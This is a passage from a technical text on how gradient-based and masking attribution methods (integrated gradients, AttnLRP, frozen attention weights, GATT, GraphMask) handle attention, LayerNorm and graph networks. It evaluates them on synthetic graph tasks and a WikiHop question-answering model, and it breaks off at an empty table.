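The integral recovers the difference between its two endpoints, so the result depends heavily on the baseline. A zero baseline query makes both attention scores 0 and splits the attention evenly, which gives the query an attribution of 0.4997 instead of 0.9993. A baseline query with a gap of 12 gives an attribution close to zero.

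Integrated gradients still fail when the function is flat along the whole path from baseline to input, as it was for the inactive ReLU unit in the graph network. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) gives another example, f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2), with the input at (0, 0) and the baseline at (−1, −1). Both x₁ and x₂ score zero, yet raising x₁ to 2.1 makes the output 0.1. With a smooth activation function, the scores are tiny instead of zero if the path stays where the function is almost flat.

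By completeness, however, the path can be flat only if the output is the same at both ends, and here it is 0 at both. An attribution of zero correctly describes the difference between the input and this baseline, but it would be wrong to conclude that no change to x₁ would matter. A baseline from the other side of the threshold, such as a prompt that leads to a different answer, avoids this problem.

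HETA adds second derivatives, which measure how the slope changes. Pramanik and colleagues show that the error of a gradient estimate for a change Δ is exactly

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left|\Delta^\top H(\xi)\, \Delta\right|$$

where H is the matrix of second derivatives at some point ξ between the two inputs. But ξ is unknown, and HETA uses the second derivatives at the input itself, where a saturated function has little curvature either. In the two-key example, adding the second-order term raises the estimate from 0.0054 to 0.048, which is still about 21 times too small. In the ReLU example, the second derivative at the input is zero as well. HETA also masks each token and measures how the model's predictions change, and that part doesn't depend on local slopes.

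### Senders with the same content

The routing term can vanish even when no weight is close to 1. Let c_u be the derivative of the output with respect to sender u's attention weight, which says how strongly the sender's content pushes the output. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, derive the gradient for the sender's score:

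$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial s_u} = a_u \sum_{w \ne u} a_w (c_u - c_w) = a_u (c_u - \bar c)$$

Here c̄ is the attention-weighted average of the c values. Raising one sender's score takes attention from the others, so the output changes only to the extent that the sender's content differs from theirs.

Suppose three senders have scores 8, 8 and 0, and contents 1, 1 and 0. The first two share almost all the attention. Setting either of their scores to 0 lowers the output by 0.0002, because the attention moves to the other sender with the same content. Setting both to 0 lowers it by 0.333. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair. As with the redundant gates in the graph network, gradients and single removals both miss the effect.

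They found such cases in every input they examined, averaging 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. These counts depend on the thresholds they chose for how much attention a sender must receive and how similar the c values must be, but the effect itself follows from the formula and doesn't depend on those thresholds.

### The covariance term

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, studied a separate problem, conservation. They asked whether the gradient × input scores of an attention head's inputs add up to the score of its output. For one receiver, with the value matrix left to the next layer, the head's output is y = Σ a_u h_u. Gradient × input gives this output the relevance R(y) = y · ∇_y f.

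Each sender's vector h_u enters y directly, with weight a_u. These direct terms contribute

$$\sum_u a_u h_u \cdot \nabla_y f = y \cdot \nabla_y f = R(y)$$

so the content alone conserves relevance. But h_u also enters through its score s_u. Since the score is linear in h_u, multiplying h_u by the score's gradient returns s_u itself. Together with the softmax derivative, this gives a second contribution:

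$$\sum_u a_u s_u (h_u - y) \cdot \nabla_y f = \mathrm{Cov}_a(s, h) \cdot \nabla_y f$$

Cov_a is the covariance between scores and token vectors across the senders, with the attention weights as probabilities. The receiver's own vector enters every score through the query. The scores are linear in that vector too, so it contributes the same amount again. In total,

$$\sum_u R(h_u) + R(\text{receiver}) = R(y) + 2\, \mathrm{Cov}_a(s, h) \cdot \nabla_y f$$

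Ali and colleagues state the result for scores and vectors with mean zero, but the terms in their appendix are covariances without that assumption.

The extra term can be large. With two senders, attention scores of 2 and 0, and contents of 1 and 0, the head contributes 0.88 to the output. Each of the two covariance terms adds 0.21, so the inputs' attribution scores add up to 1.30. If the contents are 0 and 1 instead, the head contributes 0.12, but the attribution scores add up to −0.30, so the head appears to lower the output when it raises it.

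With a gap of 8, the covariance term is only 0.0027, because a saturated softmax barely responds to changes in its input scores. Conservation almost holds, even though the gradient no longer captures the routing. A correct sum is therefore no evidence that the individual attribution scores include the effect of queries and keys.

The extra term is a correct part of the derivative. The sum of all gradient × input scores measures how the output responds when every vector grows by the same small percentage. Larger vectors carry more content and also produce larger attention scores, which sharpen the attention. The sum includes both effects, so it doesn't measure shares of the current output.

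The factor of 2 comes from the product of query and key. In a scalar example from Edin and colleagues, an input of 3, a query weight of 4 and a key weight of 5 give a score of 12 × 15 = 180. Gradient × input gives 360 because it counts the input's full effect twice, once through the query and once through the key. Edin and colleagues halve the gradient at such products but acknowledge that this is too coarse for a component that feeds mainly the query or mainly the key.

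### Relevance collapse in LayerNorm

Transformers also contain LayerNorm, a step that subtracts the mean from a set of activations and divides by their standard deviation, usually across the entries of one token's vector. With a small constant ε to prevent division by zero,

$$y_i = \frac{x_i - \mathrm{mean}(x)}{\sqrt{\varepsilon + \mathrm{Var}(x)}}$$

Ali and colleagues prove that gradient × input loses almost all relevance at this step:

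$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon + \mathrm{Var}(x)} \sum_i R(y_i)$$

To see why, make every entry of x one percent larger. The numerator grows by one percent, and so does the standard deviation, which leaves the output almost unchanged. Only ε stays fixed, and it is tiny. Since the sum of the gradient × input scores measures the response to exactly this kind of rescaling, it has to be close to zero. In symbols, the output for an input scaled by c is

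$$y(cx) = \frac{c\,(x - \mathrm{mean}(x))}{\sqrt{\varepsilon + c^2\, \mathrm{Var}(x)}}$$

and its derivative at c = 1 is y multiplied by ε/(ε + Var). With ε = 0.00001 and a variance of 1, about one part in 100,000 of the summed relevance remains.

The formula restricts only the sum of a vector's scores. Individual entries can still have large scores, but the positive and negative ones must nearly cancel, so the sum no longer shows how much this vector contributed compared with another. Ali and colleagues compared summed input scores with model outputs for a sentiment classifier and for a graph transformer that recognises digits. The sums correlated poorly with the output in both models, and in the digit model they were almost anticorrelated.

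The same flatness affects integrated gradients when the path shrinks a vector to zero just before LayerNorm. The normalised output hardly changes until the vector is very small. With the numbers above, about 95% of the change occurs in the 1% of the path nearest the baseline. The exact integral includes this part, but a sum over 50 evenly spaced midpoints recovers only about 18% of the total change.

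LayerNorm can also compensate for the removal of an attention head. If two heads add the same vector to an otherwise empty residual stream, removing one halves the stream, but LayerNorm rescales it to its original size. Removing one head therefore has almost no effect, and the gradient for scaling it is close to zero, even though the two heads together supply everything in the stream.

### Treating the weights as constants

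The remedy that Ali and colleagues propose is to treat two quantities as constants during the backward pass: the attention weights and LayerNorm's normalising factor. The forward pass stays as it was. In code, this means marking both quantities so that no gradient flows through them, then running ordinary gradient × input. A sender's share of the relevance becomes its share of the head's output:

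$$R(h_u) = \sum_v \frac{a_{v,u} h_u}{\sum_w a_{v,w} h_w} R(y_v)$$

where the division is entry by entry. Each head then distributes exactly the relevance it receives, and so does LayerNorm. In their experiments, the sums followed the outputs closely, with small differences that the authors attribute to bias terms.

A stronger argument than conservation for freezing the weights is that it makes a head's output linear in the values, as in the linear graph network. A message's score then equals the effect on the head's output of deleting that message after the softmax, multiplied by the gradient of the final output with respect to the head's output. Freezing the weights also avoids attention self-repair. In the example with scores 8, 8 and 0, the first two senders each receive half the credit.

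The drawback of freezing the attention weights is that queries receive no relevance, and keys receive none for their part in routing. In the two-sender example, the message about *Sweden* gets 0.9997 and the query gets 0, though a different query would have removed the answer. If the words of the question had determined that query, they would get no relevance for it in this head, but they could still get some through their own values or through other heads. Edin and colleagues object that freezing the weights discards potentially crucial information, although they freeze LayerNorm in their own method.

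Nor do frozen weights describe what happens when one masks a sender before the softmax. The remaining weights then grow to fill the gap, and if the output is linear in the head's result, it falls by

$$\frac{a_u}{1 - a_u}(c_u - \bar c)$$

The frozen score is a_u c_u. Masking a sender whose content matches the average has no effect, but that sender can still have a large frozen score, because the score measures what the sender supplied rather than what the model would have lost without it.

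*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) keeps the routing in the calculation. It uses a version of layer-wise relevance propagation that gives half of a head's relevance to the values and half to the attention weights. The weights' half passes back through the softmax to the scores, and what arrives is divided equally between queries and keys. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) shows that AttnLRP's softmax rule is the same as gradient × input, so it has the same problem with saturation. In the two-sender example, the attention weights receive 0.4998, but only 0.0013 reaches the scores.

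The missing relevance breaks conservation. Arras and colleagues defend this by noting that a softmax produces positive weights even when all its inputs are zero, so part of its output resembles a bias that belongs to no token. This argument is reasonable for the uniform share of attention, but it fits the saturated case less well, because the weight of 0.9997 depends on the query and would be 0.5 without the query.

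Another weakness of equal splitting is that its scores depend on the order of multiplication. You et al. demonstrate this with the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. The factors receive 6, 6 and 12 if the first two are multiplied first, but 12, 6 and 6 if the last two are. The function is the same in both cases, and setting any factor to zero removes all 24. They also built two attention networks without a softmax that compute the same function with a different order of multiplication, and the networks' AttnLRP scores had a correlation of only 0.79. Integrated gradients gave identical scores for both networks, but those scores correlated negatively with the effect of removing inputs, so consistency alone does not make an attribution faithful.

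Experiments on trained models don't settle the choice between frozen weights and AttnLRP. You et al. found that frozen weights matched the effects of removing words better than AttnLRP on one of two sentiment datasets and about equally well on the other. Arras et al. found that frozen weights were better at identifying a verb's subject in GPT-2 but worse in BERT and Llama 3.

### Recomputing the softmax

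Kramár and colleagues repair the routing term instead of dropping it. For a replacement query, they calculate the new attention weights ã exactly and use the gradient only for what comes after them:

$$\text{estimated fall} = \sum_u (a_u - \tilde a_u)\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_u}$$

In the two-sender example, this gives the correct answer, 0.9993, because the output is linear in the weights. For a replacement key, the calculation sums the changes over every token that attends to it. Correcting all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes, so the correction is practical to include in attribution patching.

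The table shows the results of applying these methods to the two-sender example with scores of 8 and 0. It compares the first sender's message with a zero message, and the query with a zero query.

| Method | First sender's message | Query |
|---|---|---|
| Actual fall in output | 0.9997 | 0.4997 |
| Gradient × input | 0.9997 | 0.0027 |
| Frozen weights (Ali and colleagues) | 0.9997 | 0 |
| AttnLRP (Achtibat and colleagues) | 0.4998 | 0.0007 |
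| Recomputed softmax (Kramár and colleagues) | 0.9997 | 0.4997 |

The two actual effects add up to more than the output of 0.9997 because the answer requires both the content and the routing. A method that must conserve the output therefore can't report both effects in full. Freezing the attention weights assigns all the credit to the content, which is suitable for tracing where the information in the output came from, given the attention the model computed. Recomputing the softmax does not conserve the output, but it estimates what would happen with a different query or key.

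The recomputed estimate still treats everything after the attention weights as linear and changes one query or key at a time. It therefore doesn't detect self-repair, where the effect appears only when several scores change together. Edin and colleagues target that case by dividing the softmax scores by a temperature of 2 during the backward pass. This flattens the softmax, giving more weight to senders with different content and so keeping their differences in the gradient. In the example with scores 8, 8 and 0, the product of weights that determines the score gradient becomes about 54 times larger.

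Edin and colleagues' method assumes that any change will alter all the interacting scores together. If a change would affect only one of them, the ordinary gradient is more accurate. They leave open how to tell in advance which scores a change in an early layer will affect.

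## Synthetic tasks where the right edges are known

Derivations show how a gradient can miss a message, but not how often this happens in a trained network. Counting misses requires knowing which messages the network used, which nobody knows for a network trained on real text. Researchers have therefore trained small networks on artificial tasks with a simple rule. If a network follows the rule perfectly, the rule should indicate which edges mattered.

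### Counting coloured edges

In 2020, Schlichtkrull and colleagues built such a task from star-shaped graphs. Each graph has a central node with 6 to 12 neighbours, and each edge to the centre has a colour. Given a query of two colours, such as black and blue, a single-layer network has to predict whether there are more black edges than blue ones. Every node starts with the same vector, which encodes the query, and an edge's colour determines the matrix and bias that turn this vector into a message. The centre adds up the messages, and a small feedforward network converts the sum into an answer. The trained network classified every example correctly.

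The model has to count both colours to do this, so the gold standard contains every black and every blue edge and no others. Precision is the share of a method's kept edges that are in the gold standard, recall is the share of gold-standard edges that the method keeps, and F1 combines the two.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure search | 100.0 | 16.7 | 28.6 |
| GNNExplainer | 100.0 | 16.8 | 28.7 |
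| Information bottleneck | 55.3 | 51.5 | 52.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 88.3 | 93.5 | 90.8 |
| Mask fitted to each graph | 96.7 | 26.2 | 41.2 |
| Mask trained across graphs | 98.8 | 100.0 | 99.4 |

Erasure search removes as many edges as it can without changing the prediction. GNNExplainer learns a weight between 0 and 1 for every edge, separately for each graph, and tries to preserve the prediction while keeping the weights small. The information bottleneck replaces part of each message with random noise, and a trained network sets how much. GraphMask uses a small neural network to determine, for each message, whether a constant can replace it.

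Integrated gradients missed 6.5% of the relevant edges. Erasure search, which tests removals directly, missed 83.3%.

### Why gradients did fairly well

Several of the problems from the derivations can't arise in this task. The network has only one layer, so no half-open gates further up can weaken the gradient, as Schlichtkrull and colleagues point out. It also has no attention softmax. A zero message is a reasonable baseline too, because the number of neighbours varies between graphs and a network that always answers correctly must handle this variation.

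Saturation can still occur. Suppose the output is the lead of black over blue, limited to the range from 0 to 1:

$$f = \min\left(1, \max\left(0,\; n_{\text{black}} - n_{\text{blue}}\right)\right)$$

With six black edges and one blue edge, the lead is 5 and the output is 1. As with the two redundant gates in the graph-network derivation, edge gradients and single removals all give zero, but integrated gradients give every edge a nonzero score. The output rises only during the first fifth of the path, so each black edge scores 0.2 and the blue edge scores −0.2.

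With three black and two blue edges, the lead is only 1, and the output rises along the whole path. Each black edge scores 1 and each blue edge −1. The scores add up to 1 in both graphs, as completeness requires, but each is five times larger in magnitude in the second. A threshold of 0.5 on absolute scores would keep all five relevant edges in the second graph and none of the seven in the first.

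The trained network had a similar problem. Schlichtkrull and colleagues rescaled the scores to between −1 and 1, took their absolute values, and chose the threshold between 0.1 and 0.9 that gave the highest F1 on validation data. No single threshold separated relevant from irrelevant edges in every graph, because the scores varied too much between graphs with different numbers of edges. Some of the gap between 90.8 and 99.4 therefore comes from turning scores into yes-or-no decisions. An edge could fall below the threshold without having a score near zero.

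The gold standard is also stricter than perfect accuracy justifies. A correct answer only requires the output to fall on the right side of a decision boundary, so adding a red edge may still shift the output slightly. A small attribution to that edge would then be faithful, but the benchmark counts it as an error if it exceeds the threshold.

### Hindsight bias

Erasure search has perfect precision because it keeps so few edges. In a graph with four black and three blue edges, it can remove all but one black edge, since black edges still outnumber blue ones. If there are at least as many blue edges as black, it can remove every edge, because the network also outputs "no" for an empty graph.

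But the network counted all seven edges. Removing one black edge from the full graph would leave three of each colour and change the answer, so every black edge that the search discards is a miss in the sense defined earlier. Schlichtkrull and colleagues call this hindsight bias. A search that is given the prediction to preserve can find a smaller set of edges that produces the same answer, such as the single black edge here, even though the network did not reach its answer that way.

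Comparing two versions of the mask tests this explanation. When the researchers fitted the mask separately to each graph, it mostly kept too few edges, and its F1 was 41.2. When they trained one mask on many graphs, its F1 was 99.4. The shared mask uses the sender's vector, the receiver's vector and the message to determine whether to keep each edge, without access to the final prediction.

The task's design makes perfect recall almost automatic for the shared mask. All neighbours start with the same vector, so edges of the same colour carry the same message, and the mask has to keep or drop them together. If it kept only the black edges, the network would wrongly answer "yes" for graphs with some black edges but at least as many blue ones, so it has to keep both colours. In a graph of words, two relevant neighbours usually send different messages, and a shared mask could learn to keep one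 and drop the other. The result shows that shared training can prevent hindsight bias, but in a task that favours shared training.

### Evidence for and against

A related task tests whether a method can find evidence against a prediction. *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer, 2021) introduced the task, and He and colleagues used it in 2025 to compare edge gradients with GNNExplainer. Each graph has 2,000 nodes, of which 10 are red, 10 are blue and the rest are grey. A one-layer linear network classifies nodes without errors by whether they have more red or more blue neighbours.

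The edge gradients matched the ground truth. They were positive for one colour, negative for the other and close to zero for grey. In a one-layer linear network, each gradient equals the effect of removing the edge, so this result confirms the theory but is not a demanding test of gradients.

When the network predicted red, GNNExplainer kept the edges from red neighbours and gave weights near zero to edges from both blue and grey neighbours. It adjusts its weights by gradient descent to make the predicted class more probable, so an edge's weight rises if its gradient is positive and falls if it is negative. A penalty on the total weight also pushes grey edges towards zero, so the final weights don't distinguish them from blue edges.

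He and colleagues reproduced these results with a much simpler rule that scores edges 1 if their gradient is above 0.001 and 0 otherwise. Its scores had an average cosine similarity of 0.998 with GNNExplainer's weights. Running GNNExplainer again for the opposite class recovered the missing evidence, and the difference between the first and second sets of weights had a similarity of 0.974 with the raw gradients. In this task, the optimisation mostly discarded information that the gradient contained.

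GNNExplainer kept all the positive evidence here but only about one edge in the star graphs, probably because of the size penalty. He et al. set the penalty very low, so the increase in probability from each additional red edge outweighed the added penalty. GNNExplainer would drop the extra edges if the penalty were higher or if one edge were enough to saturate the output.

They also trained a version with red, blue and green nodes. Edge gradients for the predicted colour were no longer negative for edges of the other colours, because the network can learn a separate score for each class. If the score for red depends only on red edges, removing a blue edge leaves it unchanged, so a gradient of zero is correct for that score. Blue edges still affect whether red wins, but showing this requires explaining the difference between the red and blue scores instead of the red score alone.

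### Tracing an infection through four layers

The infection task, also from Faber and colleagues, requires information to travel further. They generated random directed graphs with 1,000 nodes, 50 of them infected. A four-layer network with ReLU had to predict how many steps separate a node from the nearest infected one, with distances of five or more grouped into a single class. It made no errors on the test graph. The ground truth for a prediction is the shortest path from an infected node, and they used only nodes with exactly one such path.

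They scored whole walks instead of edges. The score of a walk is its term in the gradient's sum over walks, multiplied by the input at its starting node. There are usually too many walks to score each one, so the search moves back from the output one layer at a time and keeps the best partial walk at each node. Its top walk matched the true path in 99.07% of cases. An earlier method, AMP-ave, averages over the entries of each node's vector during the search and found the true path in 91.12%. Both took about eight seconds. They start from the same derivatives, so most of AMP-ave's errors must come from the averaging and not from the gradients.

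The search used by He and colleagues can miss the highest-scoring walk when the node vectors have more than one entry, although they describe it as exact. Suppose two partial walks from the output reach the same node with derivatives (1, 0) and (0, 1). Three senders pass this node the messages (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1.5), which add up to (2, 1.5). The search keeps the first partial walk because it scores 2 here and the second scores 1.5. But once the walks continue to a single sender, the first can score at most 1, while the second can score 1.5. The measured 99.07% doesn't depend on the claim of exactness, but the search isn't guaranteed to find the best walk in other networks.

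The result is stronger evidence for gradients than the one-layer tasks provide, since the network is nonlinear and information crosses up to four edges. He and colleagues also found that layerwise gradients closely matched layerwise removals in all four layers. But the ground truth is incomplete. A node is three steps from an infection only if no infected node is closer, so the network also needs information from healthy neighbours. The shortest path omits those messages, so the test cannot show whether gradients detect them.

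### Attention weights in the computation tree

For graph attention networks, a common practice is to score an edge by its average attention weight over all layers. Shin and colleagues argue that this ignores both how often the edge occurs in the computation and how much later attention weights reduce what it delivers in an early layer. Their method, GATT, accounts for both. It scores the edge from i to j, for a prediction at node v in a network of L layers, as

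$$\phi_{i,j}^{v} = \sum_{m=1}^{L} \left[ A^{(L)} A^{(L-1)} \cdots A^{(m+1)} \right]_{v,j} \, a_{j,i}^{(m)}$$

Here a is the attention weight that j gives to i in layer m. The product of attention matrices measures how much of j's vector after layer m reaches the target v through the remaining layers. For the last layer, the product is 1 if j is the target and 0 otherwise. In the paper's two-layer example, the edge that occurs twice has a weight of 0.9 in the first layer and 0.25 in the second, and the target's self-loop has a weight of 0.25 in the second layer. The edge's score is 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.475.

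GATT's formula resembles the gradient's sum over walks, with an attention weight in place of each derivative, though GATT is not a gradient method. It therefore measures how messages are routed but not what they contain. A sender with a large attention weight gets a high score even if its value vector has no effect on the output. The scores are also never negative, so GATT could not separate evidence for red from evidence against it.

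Shin and colleagues tested the method on the infection task and on BA-Shapes, in which 80 house-shaped groups of five nodes are attached to a random graph and the edges of the house are the ground truth. They used three-layer GAT networks and the later variant, GATv2, each with a single attention head. The table gives some of their results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true edge scores higher than a randomly chosen other edge. Saliency scores are based on the plain gradient.

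| Method | BA-Shapes, GAT | Infection, GAT | BA-Shapes, GATv2 | Infection, GATv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GATT | 0.959 | 0.998 | 0.962 | 0.863 |
| Average attention | 0.798 | 0.879 | 0.788 | 0.472 |
| Saliency | 0.956 | 0.824 | 0.963 | 0.771 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.623 | 0.947 | 0.523 | 0.785 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.892 | 0.927 | 0.932 | 0.761 |
| GraphMask | 0.532 | 0.686 | 0.512 | 0.536 |
| Random scores | 0.498 | 0.481 | 0.498 | 0.500 |

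GATT did best on the infection task. On BA-Shapes it did about as well as saliency, while another method, FastDnX, scored above 0.99. GraphMask was almost perfect on the star graphs but close to random on BA-Shapes. Integrated gradients did much worse than saliency on BA-Shapes but better on the infection task, so these results don't support a general ranking of gradient methods.

This may be partly because nodes in BA-Shapes have no informative features, so a method that attributes the output to node features has little information to use. Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues found a similar split in *Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks* (2020), which compared attribution methods on graphs with known answers. Integrated gradients was one of the two most accurate methods overall, but on datasets that contained only graph structure, the best method was GradCAM, which applies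 gradient × input to the vectors inside the network.

Shin and colleagues also compared GATT with an intervention on seven real datasets. They set one edge's attention score to zero before the softmax and measured how much the probability of the predicted class fell. The correlation between this drop and the edge's GATT score ranged from 0.69 to 0.88 for GAT but only from 0.03 to 0.27 for GATv2, though the GATv2 correlation was usually still higher than the one for average attention. Setting a score to zero does not remove the message, and it gives the sender more attention if the score was negative, so some of the disagreement may come from the intervention itself.

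Both parts of the design contributed to the result. For a three-layer GAT on Cora, a network of scientific papers, the correlation was 0.86 with the full formula. It fell to 0.64 without the later attention weights and to 0.69 when the researchers averaged over an edge's occurrences instead of adding them. The correlation for average attention was 0.10.

### Planted rules and learned rules

All these scores depend on the network solving the task as its designer intended. Faber and colleagues object that it may not. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), they consider it improper to evaluate explanations by removing parts of real graphs, and they recommend synthetic data with a known answer. But they also list conditions under which the known answer is misleading.

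A network may treat one class as the default. *DT+GNN* (2022) shows this with a graph network built from decision trees, whose rules a person can read. The task was to tell graphs containing a house from graphs containing a cycle. The network learned to recognise houses and classified everything else as a cycle. An explanation that highlighted the cycle would match the planted answer but misdescribe the network. The star graphs have the same asymmetry, since the answer for a graph with no edges is "no".

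A network may also need only part of the planted pattern. In another task from *DT+GNN*, cycles hang from a tree and the network has to identify the nodes in them. It identified nodes with exactly two neighbours, then nodes connected to those, which was enough to separate the cycles from the tree without checking whether the nodes formed a closed loop. A faithful method would lose points here for leaving out edges that the network did not use. This could have contributed to GraphMask's low score on BA-Shapes, because a mask that drops unnecessary edges may drop part of a house. The AUROC alone cannot show whether the mask or the ground truth was wrong.

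Finally, a trivial method can match the planted answer by chance, for example by selecting the nearest nodes. In the infection task, the true path always ends at the target, so favouring nearby edges helps. GATT does this by design, and Shin and colleagues acknowledge that on BA-Shapes it emphasises the house edges closest to the target. Their comparison includes random scores but no ranking by distance alone, so it is unclear how much of GATT's advantage comes from proximity.

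These doubts remain even when the network's accuracy is high. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues found that attributions agreed less with the planted answer late in training, and that the timing of this decline was unrelated to how well the network generalised. The benchmark cannot show whether the network had changed how it solved the task or the attributions had become less faithful.

The objection is weakest for the two counting tasks, where a one-layer network that adds up messages can hardly avoid counting both colours. Faber and colleagues designed their own tasks to make the planted answer more reliable, and the code for *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* includes the negative-evidence task, the infection task and a community task. The objection is strongest for BA-Shapes, since many parts of a house might be enough to identify it.

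These networks also differ greatly from current text models. The star-graph network uses vectors of 50 numbers, and the infection network uses vectors of 20. None is a transformer, so none combines many attention heads with LayerNorm and residual connections, where the derivations predict some of the largest errors. The inputs are also simpler, since a node's vector contains a colour or an infection status, while a word's vector in a text model often already contains information about other words. For the question-answering network, Schlichtkrull and colleagues conclude that people cannot construct a gold standard.

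## Removing messages from trained text models

To find out which messages a trained network needs, one can remove some and see whether its answers change. In 2017, Marcheggiani and Titov tested their semantic-role model for Chinese by deleting all dependency arcs of one type at test time, without retraining, and measuring the fall in performance. Complement arcs, which in Chinese often link a relative clause to its marker, mattered most. Arcs for time expressions make up only about 2% of the total but were also important.

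A test like this describes a whole dataset rather than a single prediction. A question-answering graph can have thousands of edges, which leaves too many subsets of messages to try when looking for the smallest set that one prediction needs. GraphMask (Schlichtkrull et al., 2020) instead trains a small network to choose which messages to remove.

### How GraphMask chooses

GraphMask leaves the text model's weights unchanged. It first runs the model normally and records each message together with the vectors of its sender and receiver. A small network with one hidden layer then turns these three vectors into a single number γ for every edge in every layer. A higher γ makes the message more likely to stay. For the question-answering model, the small network uses only the sender and receiver vectors, because computing a separate message for every possible pair of nodes would take too long.

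The number γ then controls a random gate z:

$$s = \sigma\left(\frac{\log \varepsilon - \log(1-\varepsilon) + \gamma}{\tau}\right), \qquad z = \min\left(1, \max\left(0,\; l + (r - l)\,s\right)\right)$$

Here σ is the S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, ε is a random number between 0 and 1, and τ is a constant set to 1/3. The ends l and r lie just outside the range from 0 to 1. The paper prints them in the opposite order, which would close the gates that γ is meant to open. With l = −0.2 and r = 1.2, for example, s = 0.1 gives −0.06, which the formula clips to exactly 0.

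A yes-or-no choice would have a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent could not train it. The clipped gate can be exactly 0 or 1, but it also takes values in between, where its derivative is nonzero. Exact zeros matter because a message scaled down to 1% still carries information that later layers could amplify.

Where a gate is 0, the receiver gets that layer's learned constant b instead of the message. The masked model runs from bottom to top, and each layer computes its messages from the node vectors that the masked layer below produced, so the final output reflects the combined effect of all the removals.

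Training looks for the fewest messages that keep the output nearly the same:

$$\min_{\pi,\, b} \sum_{\text{examples}} \sum_{k} \sum_{(u,v)} \mathbf{1}\left[z_{u,v}^{(k)} \neq 0\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad D\left[f(G)\,\|\,f(G_S)\right] \le \beta$$

The sum counts the open gates over all layers k and edges (u,v). The small network has the parameters π, and D measures how far the output on the masked graph G_S differs from the output on the full graph G. Schlichtkrull and colleagues set the tolerance β to 0.03 for every task. To use gradient descent, they fold the constraint into one objective:

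$$\max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \min_{\pi,\, b} \sum_{\text{examples}} \left( \sum_{k} \sum_{(u,v)} \mathbf{1}\left[z_{u,v}^{(k)} \neq 0\right] + \lambda \left( D\left[f(G)\,\|\,f(G_S)\right] - \beta \right) \right)$$

The multiplier λ sets how heavily training penalizes changes to the output. It rises while the difference exceeds the tolerance, which pushes gates open, and falls once the difference is small enough, which lets more gates close. Training begins with all gates open and only the top layer masked, then adds the lower layers one at a time. Since a single λ covers all examples, the tolerance applies to the average difference, and an individual answer can still change. One should check that an example's answer is unchanged before treating the messages removed by its closed gates as unnecessary.

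### Why the mask must not know the answer

The objective could also be used for a single question, but the result would suffer from the hindsight bias seen in the star graphs. With gates fitted to each question separately, 91.0% of the kept messages were in the top layer and 0.4% in the bottom layer. GNNExplainer, which also fits each question separately, kept mostly top-layer edges that lead into the predicted answer. Those few messages are enough to reproduce the answer, because the model picks the candidate with the highest-scoring mention.

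GraphMask must apply one rule to many questions, including some outside its training data, and at each layer the rule can use only information from that layer. For the query about Thorildsplan, it cannot use the model's eventual choice of *Sweden* to keep the bottom-layer messages to *Sweden* and drop those to *Denmark*. This protection against hindsight is probably weaker in the top layer, where two earlier layers may already have made the chosen answer's vector recognisable.

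A closed gate shows that the learned constant can replace the message, but not that the model ignored the message. Suppose a node adds up messages that are all either +1 or −1. If the learned constant is −1, GraphMask can close the gate on every −1 message without changing the output, even though changing one of those messages to +1 would raise the sum by 2. GraphMask can also drop one of two messages that carry the same information.

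### What the question-answering model needed

Schlichtkrull and colleagues applied GraphMask to a version of the question-answering model that uses GloVe word vectors instead of ELMo. A word's GloVe vector is the same in every sentence, so the node for *Sweden* starts with no information about the document that mentions it and can get that information only through the graph's edges. The model has three graph layers and correctly answers 59.0% of the questions in the WikiHop dataset, which have about 20 candidate answers each on average.

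With 27% of the messages left, accuracy was still 58.6%. Removing a random quarter of these lowered it to 55.2%, removing half lowered it to 52.8%, and removing all of them lowered it to 45.2%. So removing the first 73% of messages lowered accuracy by 0.4 points, while removing the next 7% lowered it by 3.4. The researchers also trained the mask with five random seeds. Agreement between the five masks was 0.65 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so the choice of messages doesn't depend mainly on the seed, although all five masks could share the same bias.

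The table shows how the kept messages divide among edge types and layers, as percentages of all kept messages.

| Edge type | Kept, bottom layer | Kept, middle layer | Kept, top layer | Share of all edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complement | 31.9 | 0 | 0 | 73.5 |
| Same document | 5.9 | 17.7 | 10.7 | 13.2 |
| Same string | 9.4 | 11.1 | 8.9 | 8.1 |
| Coreference | 4.4 | 0 | 0 | 4.2 |
| Total | 51.6 | 28.8 | 19.6 | 100 |

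Complement edges, which join otherwise unlinked mentions, supply most of the kept messages in the bottom layer and none above it. Schlichtkrull and colleagues suggest that the model first uses them to pool context from the whole graph. Most of the kept paths combine information over two or three steps. About 52% consist of a complement edge followed by two same-string or same-document edges, and another 22% consist of a complement edge followed by only one.

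GraphMask kept some coreference edges in the GloVe version, although De Cao and colleagues had lost only 0.3 points, from 65.1% to 64.8%, when they retrained their ELMo version without such edges. Only 2.3% of the kept coreference edges joined mentions with identical strings, compared with 32.4% in the whole dataset, so the model apparently used coreference where string matching failed. The small loss is compatible with this, because a retrained model can learn to manage without an edge type that the existing model uses, and masking tests the existing model.

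GraphMask kept at least one edge at a mention of the query's subject, such as *Thorildsplan*, in 92.7% of cases, even though every node's starting vector already includes the query. The share of kept edges on paths that start from the query's subject rose from 11.8% in the bottom layer to 42.7% in the middle and 73.8% at the top.

However, such a path doesn't show that its endpoint is the answer. The predicted answer was connected to the query's subject in 72.1% of cases, compared with 69.2% for the average candidate. The network also carries evidence about *Denmark* and *Italy*, which it needs to reject them.

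### Credit by layer

Schlichtkrull and colleagues then compared how three methods divide their scores among the layers. They also removed all the edges of one layer at a time and measured accuracy.

| Layer | Integrated gradients | GNNExplainer | GraphMask | Accuracy without the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
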